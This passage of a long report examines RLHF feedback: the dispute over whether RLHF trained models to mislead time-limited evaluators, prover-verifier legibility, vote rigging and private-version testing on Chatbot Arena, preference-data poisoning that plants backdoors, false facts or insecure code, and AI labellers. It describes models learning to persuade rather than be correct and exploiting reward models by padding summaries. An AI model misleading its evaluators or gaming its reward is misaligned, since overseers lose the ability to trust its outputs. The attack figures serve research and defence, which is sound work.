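For the programming task, the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Withholding the reward from programs that exceed the limit encourages dense code, which could explain some of the tangled programs that evaluators found hard to read.

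A developer preparing a commercial model would normally treat the missing stories as a bug and fix it. When a model can't find the answer and the reward model scoring it can't check the answer, training can teach it little except how to persuade. The original paper didn't mention either restriction. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the researchers' own setup may have induced the deception, as in the experiments from which Wen and colleagues had tried to distinguish theirs.

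### One corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because Llama 2 can't read more than 4,096 tokens at once. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to ask for evidence.

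In the corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training score rose, so there was no sign that the score improved at the expense of correctness. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues put the restrictions back and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story explains the large improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, even though the stories were missing again. This run doesn't support the claim in their summary that the missing information entirely explains the original effect, because the newer model, the new instructions or both were enough to remove the decline. The run does support their more modest point that the original result is fragile.

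The re-examination also has a large gap, because no people judged the corrected model's answers. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers may have become more convincing. If evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still fall from 24% to 20%, because fewer answers would be wrong. Users would be better off overall but less able to catch the remaining mistakes. The team couldn't test the other two settings on its tight academic budget, as each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days.

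### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues stood by their claim in a response included with the version posted online in December 2025, describing the study as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can examine it. They wrote that they had designed the reward to be flawed but had not designed the deception, since they never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the exploitation intentional. They added that common training software shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford the computing needed to process full texts.

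The researchers defended withholding the story from the reward model as a way to imitate real supervision, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. This defence has some merit, since their own evaluators couldn't have read a whole passage in three minutes. But a hurried person with the passage on screen can still look up a suspicious quotation, and the reward model couldn't. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the full stories either, but they had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

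The reply is also in tension with the original paper, which presented its setup as a standard form of RLHF and contrasted it with rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues now call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

### What survives the dispute

Neither side disputes that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say the problem is clear in theory and has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. But they doubt that this experiment shows how far models act on the incentive when paid labellers provide the labels.

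The human measurements are also still valid. Human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the models had trained against a score that didn't depend on whether answers were correct. Something similar could happen wherever labellers can't check what they are judging. But the question-answering figures, including the often-quoted rise of 24 points, don't estimate the effect of RLHF with a competent reward model.

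The programming result is less affected. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions reached the model intact, and in the December 2025 version of their critique, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests is also a realistic shortcut in training. But the result comes from ten evaluators, barely reaches conventional statistical significance (p = 0.049), and involves no preference labels.

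### Answers that are correct but hard to check

People can also lose the ability to judge a model's answers when the model was never trained on human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for reaching the correct answer. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

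In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 paid contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, and made 15,983 judgements in total. They were slower on solutions the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, and made nearly twice as many errors. Both differences were larger on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

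This complicates the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model on true correctness did little to make it more misleading. One possible reason is that their question-answering evaluators found the control model's arguments weak and often chose "unsure", which didn't count as approval. People have less chance to be cautious when they judge long, strange solutions under a strict time limit. In either case, an increase in errors doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to exploit its evaluators.

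Kirchner and colleagues also tested a remedy. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In a "helpful" role, the large model is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on those wrong solutions, and the cycle repeats. By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had before training, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by training a second model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check.

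Two other experiments compare satisfaction with honesty or usefulness. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. *RLHS* (2025) found that when ratings came immediately, satisfaction rose but real benefit to the user fell sharply. Both rose when the rating took account of a simulated outcome. These results support the general concern more than the specific claim about evaluators, because someone can be satisfied with an answer without wrongly believing it is correct.

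### Paying for more minutes

All of these evaluators worked under time limits, and developers pay mostly for evaluators' time. The QuALITY passages run to about 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a passage. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so 15 minutes at the same hourly rate would have cost up to $15. The extra time would probably have reduced errors, since the dataset takes its correct answers from three to five people who had no time limit. However, the researchers didn't vary the limit or compare evaluators of different skill.

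*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how time and practice relate to accuracy. In this Google DeepMind study, people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. In the first round, they completed about 25 checks an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, they completed about 13 an hour, and those working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. The table prices these judgements at $22.50 an hour, the earlier estimate of what a developer pays for a worker who earns $15.

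| Judgement | Time | Price | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sentence, first round | 2.4 minutes | $0.89 | 24.9% |
| Checking a sentence, after practice | 4.6 minutes | $1.73 | 17.3% |
| Judging an answer about a long passage, before RLHF | 3 minutes | $1.13 | 40.8–42.9% |
| Judging an answer about a long passage, after RLHF | 3 minutes | $1.13 | 48.2–58.5% |
| Judging a program, before RLHF | 9.0 minutes | $3.38 | 31.3% |
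| Judging a program, after RLHF | 9.3 minutes | $3.49 | 45.7% |

The tasks differ too much in difficulty to compare. Within the fact-checking task, practice and time increased together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The later speed is also an average that includes people who had AI help.

Slower checks by practised people were better value than more votes. In the first round, each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. At $22.50 an hour, those ratings would cost $4.91 per sentence, nearly three times as much as one check from a practised person, who was right slightly more often. If people had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so many of them were evidently making the same mistakes on the same sentences. A program that passes every simple test is likely to fool several evaluators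 for the same reason.

### When AI assistance helps

A developer can also give evaluators an AI assistant, but it may mislead them too. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. On its own, the model was right 87.7% of the time, well above the average person, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. The researchers tested which parts of its output helped people on those sentences.

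Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to about 86% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing only the evidence, which was search results and quotations, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on these sentences rose to 73.3%. People therefore benefited from the material they could check for themselves. The model's arguments, like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, persuaded people whether or not the conclusions were true.

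Combining human and model judgements worked best, with 91.3% accuracy. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's judgement where it was confident and used a majority vote of people who had search results and quotations for the other 280 sentences. At $22.50 an hour, the human part would cost about $1.40 per sentence, averaged over all the sentences. This is less than paying one practised person to check every sentence, but it leaves out the cost of running the model.

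In the later round, when people had improved, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were working alone. A developer would have to keep testing whether an assistant still helps its users.

Assistance can also save time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether debt-collection cases meet the legal requirements for a ruling when the defendant hasn't responded. The tool pointed reviewers to supporting passages, and their accuracy improved by 6.0%. They also spent over 25% less time on each requirement, which would lower the cost of each check by about a quarter at a fixed hourly rate.

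## Chatbot Arena and planted feedback: what dishonest votes can do

Evaluators who are short of time can make mistakes, but they are usually trying to reach the right verdict, whereas a voter on a public website may simply want a particular model to win. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes. It opened in 2023 and had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. That is about 58 times the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2, and the voters were unpaid.

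### From anonymous votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each of these contests a battle.

Arena applies the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The site displays the scores on a scale like the one used in chess:

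P(model A beats model B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Models with similar scores can therefore swap places after a small change in the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes in an Arena dataset, or about two votes, changed which model came first. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Rankings from MT-bench, for which expert labellers compared answers to carefully written prompts, were notably more stable.

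Most visitors do seem to vote sensibly. *Testing the Testers* (2025) cites agreement of 72–83% between Arena's voters and experts.

The votes can also influence how developers train models. Arena tests unreleased models under code names and gives their developers conversation data to help improve the models. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers received samples of up to 20% of the votes. Researchers also train on the votes that Arena publishes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models. A dishonest vote could therefore distort a ranking and later become a poisoned label in training data.

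### Llama 4 and the private versions

In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled, because the model they could use seemed no better than some that ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Even if every vote was honest, the score was for a model that the public couldn't download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review and added the publicly available version to the site.

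Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. The researchers examined data from about 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that developers could test many versions but publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

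Publishing only the best score from many versions of a model is best-of-n selection. Even if the versions are equally good, one will score too high by luck. The table shows the estimated expected advantage when the versions are identical, assuming no ties and evenly matched opponents whose scores are known.

| Votes per version | Best of 2 versions | Best of 10 versions | Best of 27 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
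| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 4 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 5 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise until enough new votes arrive.

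The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary figure for how much versions differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes accumulate. This estimate is close to those in the table, so a much larger gain would require real differences between the versions.

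Arena considers it useful to help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes on Arena isn't necessarily the best for other purposes, and Meta entered a different version from the one it released for download.

### What Arena changed

Arena accepted some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations and rejected others. The table compares the recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April 2026.

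| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time | Developers may test multiple versions, subject to capacity |
| Disclose which models have been retired | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose models for battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for some new and leading models |

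Under a 2026 rule, if a developer tests a model anonymously on Arena before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The rule doesn't specify how many are enough. In 2025 Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

Arena also addressed the confusion over Llama 4. A developer that wants a ranking for an unreleased model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

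### Who gets the data, and what it is worth

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% combined. Arena replied that open models had a 40.9% share and that the calculation left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose developers don't release everything used to build them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts those models separately, at 29.7%. Together the two groups received 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about what counts as open.

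Testing more versions also brings in more data. When Cohere had three versions on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of this data by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on different mixtures. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and tested each on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

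| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result didn't measure performance with Arena's human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with Arena's own. The models learned by imitating answers, so the experiment measures the value of Arena's prompts and answers more than the value of its votes.

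### How many votes it takes to move a model

Three groups of researchers estimated the effect of dishonest voting by altering or adding to Arena's past votes, which left the public ranking untouched.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested the effect of dishonest votes using 55,000 votes on 64 models (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). When 10% of the votes dishonestly favoured a chosen model, each of the three models tested rose at least four places. The 10% seems to refer to the chosen model's own votes, because all three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of battles. If so, an attack needed fewer than 200 votes on average.

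Careless voting also changed the ranking. When 10% of votes were random, one of the three models rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. In a dataset this small, even random votes can change the order of models with similar scores.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a much larger record of about 1.7 million votes. Its researchers, from Google and several universities, could recognise a chosen model's anonymous answers with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker still has to submit far more prompts than dishonest votes, because the chosen model doesn't appear every time.

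| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom usually have fewer votes, so each new one moves them further.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that exploits how the formula links all the scores, so that a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third. With 20,000 new votes, the method raised six small models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places for voting only when the chosen model appeared. This test was idealised because the attacker knew every model's identity. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, two versions of the method gained about 5 and 3 places on average.

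### What the defences add to the price

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that rigging Arena would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. The real site already had bot protection, limits on voting and checks for suspicious users, so the estimate does not apply to it. The researchers worked with Arena on further defences, including logins and tests to distinguish people from software.

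Requiring logins makes each account more expensive to obtain, and limiting votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts. Ignoring repeated prompts could make an attack much more expensive. The researchers estimated that it would add about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first. This defence may do little against a developer that can easily recognise its own model's answers.

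Detecting dishonest voters is harder, because honest people also disagree. A statistical check can compare someone's votes with those of ordinary users, but an attacker can evade it by voting normally in most battles. Adding random error to the published scores makes normal voting harder to imitate, but it also makes the ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong prediction from past results. Even with the strictest version of this filter, their attack still raised the target model six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes for unlikely winners.

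In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts to the live Arena site and recorded votes despite its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model. Arena has since added defences, so this result doesn't show how easily someone could vote automatically today.

### Poisoned labels in training data

Dishonest votes matter more if developers train on them. *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Other researchers manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels, but they chose those labels for their likely effect, which would require access to the dataset.

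Ordinary users have less control, because they can rate a model's answers but can't edit its training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings alone can plant false information. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small public model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them dishonest. The table shows how often the model then gave the planted answer.

| What the researchers planted | Choosing between two options | Answering an open question |
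|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 65% | No effect with this many ratings |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No effect with this many ratings |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the made-up animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. General test scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would probably miss the attack.

Even when the researchers planted 5,000 ratings in a dataset of 10,000, the model gave planted answers to open questions only 16% of the time. This weak result matters because people normally ask chatbots open questions. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write such code and training only had to make that more likely.

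The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains a model directly on approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues reported that the model made the planted choice on 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. They didn't test commercial systems, which may have other safeguards.

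### Why honest feedback may not dilute the poison

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest this happened because the dishonest ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while most of the honest ones were about something else.

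Suppose, for example, that 200 honest comparisons concern a particular company, and 77% favour an answer that criticises it. Adding 108 dishonest votes for the favourable answer would tie the two sides at 154 each. Those 108 votes would make up less than 0.01% of a dataset the size of Llama 2's, and honest comparisons about cooking or programming would do little to counter them. Changing existing labels would take only 54 changes, because each one moves a vote from one side to the other.

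*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that the number of added comparisons needed to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This appears to conflict with the experiment, but the two may concern different kinds of attack. Changing a model's behaviour in general means outweighing honest feedback on many subjects, while planting one claim means outweighing it only on that subject.

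Other theoretical work studies attacks that reverse preference labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses how few reversals could produce a chosen reward model, and reports that some proposed attacks could achieve the same result with fewer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. These conditions could help a developer decide how much checking it needs to do, if its training resembles the mathematical model.

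### How much protection vetting gives

A developer that pays known labellers can exclude anonymous voters, but it still has to trust the people it hires. If each Llama 2 comparison took five minutes, 0.5% of them would take about 590 hours, and one full-time labeller could work nearly that long during the 14-week collection. The risk from a dishonest labeller is greater when fewer people do the work. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the 28 busiest labellers contributed an average of at least 1.8% of the comparisons each.

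A dishonest labeller wouldn't necessarily succeed with 0.5% of the data, because researchers can choose the most damaging examples, while labellers usually judge whatever pairs they are given. But Meta's labellers wrote their own prompts, which would make it easier for a dishonest one to concentrate on one subject.

The usual quality checks are designed mainly to catch careless work. Someone who lies about a single subject can answer the gold-standard items correctly and agree with colleagues on almost everything else. A better defence is to have three randomly chosen people judge each pair. If 1% of labellers are dishonest, only about 0.03% of pairs will have a dishonest majority. But a single dishonest vote can still decide a pair when the other two labellers disagree, and the labelling costs three times as much.

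Developers can reduce the expense by using extra labels only on sensitive subjects and limiting how much data comes from any one person. They can also switch to a training method designed to withstand reversed labels, such as the one proposed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The paper notes that much of the earlier work on existing datasets addressed random errors rather than deliberate attacks.

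Training on feedback from the public is riskier because a developer knows much less about who is voting. The developer can limit ratings per account and exclude suspicious prompts, but verifying every voter would lose much of the speed and low cost that make this feedback attractive. Verification also wouldn't be enough, because the GPT-4o update showed that honest users' ratings can cause harm.

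None of these studies documents a real case in which someone poisoned the human preference data of a commercial model. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Bettors already had a financial motive to try, because a betting market used the ranking to decide which company had the best model (Mousterou, 2025). Someone later claimed online to have made money by rigging the votes, but the claim is unverified. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because developers disclose little about their preference data and a planted falsehood can look like an ordinary model mistake.

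## Replacing human labels with AI labels: what is saved and what is lost

With AI feedback, a language model rather than a person picks the better of two answers, and the rest of the training can stay the same. The swap is therefore a useful test of where a problem comes from. A problem that goes away came from using human labellers, while one that remains comes from the training method or from something that people and language models have in common.

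AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 to more than $10, and an AI comparison costs less than one cent. The comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2 cost an estimated $8 million, while the same number of AI comparisons would cost about $14,000 at one cent each. AI labels also arrive much faster, and the developer doesn't have to recruit or schedule workers.

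Meta couldn't have saved this money in 2023. Lambert writes that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 weren't reliable enough to judge answers, and that the ability emerged with GPT-4.

### The first direct comparison

Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model compared answers to harmful requests, each time using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. According to Wolfe, in *RLAIF*, this produced about 182,000 harmlessness comparisons, which Anthropic combined with about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Anthropic didn't test the AI labels against human labels for the same task.

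In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had PaLM 2 Large, then one of the company's main models, judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI, and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic. The model wrote a short explanation, and the researchers then measured how likely it was to write "1" or "2" as its choice, so a label could record a 60–40 preference instead of only a winner.

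The researchers trained one copy of a much smaller model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. People then ranked the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named in each row, along with an estimate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
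|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well. On the harmlessness task, people rated 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. But a model can score well on this measure by refusing to help, and the researchers didn't measure how useful these answers were.

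Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate used GPT-4's prices at the time and allowed for judging every pair twice, and the human estimate used Google Cloud's price per word for human labelling. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. Human labels were then about 11 times as expensive as AI labels, and going by Lambert's 2026 prices, they are now at least 100 times as expensive.

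The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels. It was right 74.2% of the time on summaries, compared with 79.3%, and 67.8% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 76.0%. Yet people liked the resulting language models equally well, so agreement with human labels is an imperfect guide to how useful a set of AI labels will be.

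### A newer comparison with mixed results

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025; not the team that modelled flipped labels) repeated the comparison in *RLTHF*, with GPT-4o as the labeller. They trained models directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning, and measured how often the trained models beat the starting model.

On summaries, AI labels again did nearly as well as human labels, with a win rate of 59.2% compared with 60.2%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7% and AI labels only 49.2%, so training on the AI labels brought no improvement.

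It isn't clear why this result differs from the one at Google. The researchers used a different labeller and a different training method, and gave GPT-4o general instructions they hadn't carefully tuned. They also used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the final answers, whereas Google used people. No study has compared human and AI labels across all the subjects a chatbot has to handle, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 7*.

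### A precise answer that is wrong

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. Human labels are harder to collect and clean, but he expects them to provide a reliable signal once cleaned. AI labels are easier to start using, but their consistent errors can affect the trained model in unexpected ways.

Suppose a developer has $2,000 to find out whether users prefer concise or detailed answers, and 55% of users really prefer concise ones. With n independent labels, the typical random error (the standard error) is:

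√(0.55 × 0.45 / n)

At $2 each, $2,000 buys 1,000 human labels, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. At one cent each, it buys 200,000 AI labels and reduces the error to about 0.1 points. But suppose 55% of people prefer concise answers and the AI labeller has a 6-point bias towards detailed ones. The AI labels would then put the share at about 49%, and the developer would pick the wrong winner. Doubling the number of AI labels would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. Just 69 human labels, costing $138, would identify the right winner about 80% of the time.

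The bias matters most when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of users preferred concise answers, the estimate from the same AI labeller would be 54%, which would still identify the majority preference correctly.

This example assumes that the human labellers are unbiased, which is the weakest point in Lambert's rule. In the datasets discussed earlier, people favoured longer answers and agreement with the user, and missed errors in confident answers. If the human labellers in the example shared the 6-point bias towards detail, both sets of labels would probably give the wrong winner, and the AI labels would cost less. Human data is low in bias only compared with AI data, and Lambert gives no measurements of the difference.

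The claim that AI labels have little noise also needs qualification. When Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 Large the same pair of summaries in reverse order, it chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, almost always the first. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did this in 56% of cases, almost always with the second. To reduce this effect, they had the model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the cost of a label but is still cheap.

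Having the same AI labeller judge the same pair several times may not help. When Lee and colleagues averaged judgements based on 16 different explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much the explanations varied. The 200,000 AI labels in the example would therefore need to cover many different pairs.

Measuring an AI labeller's bias is difficult because researchers usually treat the human labels as correct. An AI labeller that detects a factual error the human missed is then scored as wrong. The 78.0% figure also looks better than it is. Lee and colleagues compared it with the 73–77% rate at which people agree on OpenAI's summaries, but they tested the AI labeller only on pairs where the human labeller was confident.

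### Biases that AI labels share with human ones

AI labels can also favour longer answers. In RLCD, which used no human judgements, the longer answer won more often than in WebGPT or the Stack Exchange data, where people chose. In the Google experiment, training on human labels raised the average summary length from 132 characters to 161, and training on AI labels raised it to 164. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since people still preferred both trained models to the starting model after the adjustment for length.

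AI judges can pick up these preferences from people. They learn from human writing, and many have gone through RLHF, so a judge trained to give confident, agreeable answers may favour such answers from other models. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could then amplify the bias. But the PaLM 2 models that labelled their data had not been through reinforcement learning, so earlier RLHF can't explain any preference those models had for longer answers.

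Language models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, a bias that human labellers have no reason to share. Lambert calls this self-preference bias and cites research that found it, but he doesn't say how strong it is. If a developer uses one model as a judge to choose between answers from several others, the bias could give an unearned advantage to answers that resemble the judge's style. If the developer then trains the next judge on the winning answers, the bias could grow.

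A model's judgements of its own answers can still be useful despite self-preference. In one of the Google experiments, the labeller and the model in training began as exactly the same model. After training, people preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time, so the model could evidently pick out better answers than it usually wrote.

A dataset labelled by one AI model also reflects only that model's judgements. Even the small group who labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF data had different opinions and made different mistakes, whereas a single model is likely to repeat the same mistakes on similar prompts. If several developers use the same model to label their data, their chatbots may end up sharing its weaknesses.

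### Exploitation without human labellers

Replacing people with an AI judge solves the problem of anonymous voters and careless workers, though the developer now has to trust whoever built the judge. The switch doesn't stop the model in training from exploiting its reward. In the Google experiment, models trained on human labels and models trained on AI labels both learned to add pointless full stops and spaces to the end of their summaries. Lee and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting their reward models, and removed the extra characters before people saw the summaries.

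AI feedback helps with labels that go out of date. Lee and colleagues left out the reward model and had a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so the scores always applied to what the model being trained was currently writing. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model first. But a model can still learn to write answers that the judge overrates.

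### Sending the hard cases to people

Several methods try to combine cheap AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. Simply pooling the two may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries, it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses people to correct the AI labeller's likely mistakes:

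1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They sort the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right. A strongly negative gap suggests that it is wrong, and the method reverses it automatically.
3. People judge some of the doubtful pairs, which have small or mildly negative gaps.
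4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trusted AI labels, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 74.7% of the time. After people labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model was right 89.6% of the time. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Language models trained on these improved labels won 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons with the starting model, slightly more than models trained on human labels alone.

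At the Llama 2 price of $5.64 per comparison, labelling 100,000 comparisons by hand would cost $564,000. Labelling only 6% of them by hand would cost about $34,000, and the AI labels would add less than $1,000. The human labels were essential, because accuracy barely changed after five rounds of the process without them.

The savings may be smaller in practice, because the labels that Xu and colleagues tried to match may have been cleaner than ordinary crowdworkers' choices. An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high for Anthropic's data, on which Google's reward models reached only 72–76% with full human labelling.

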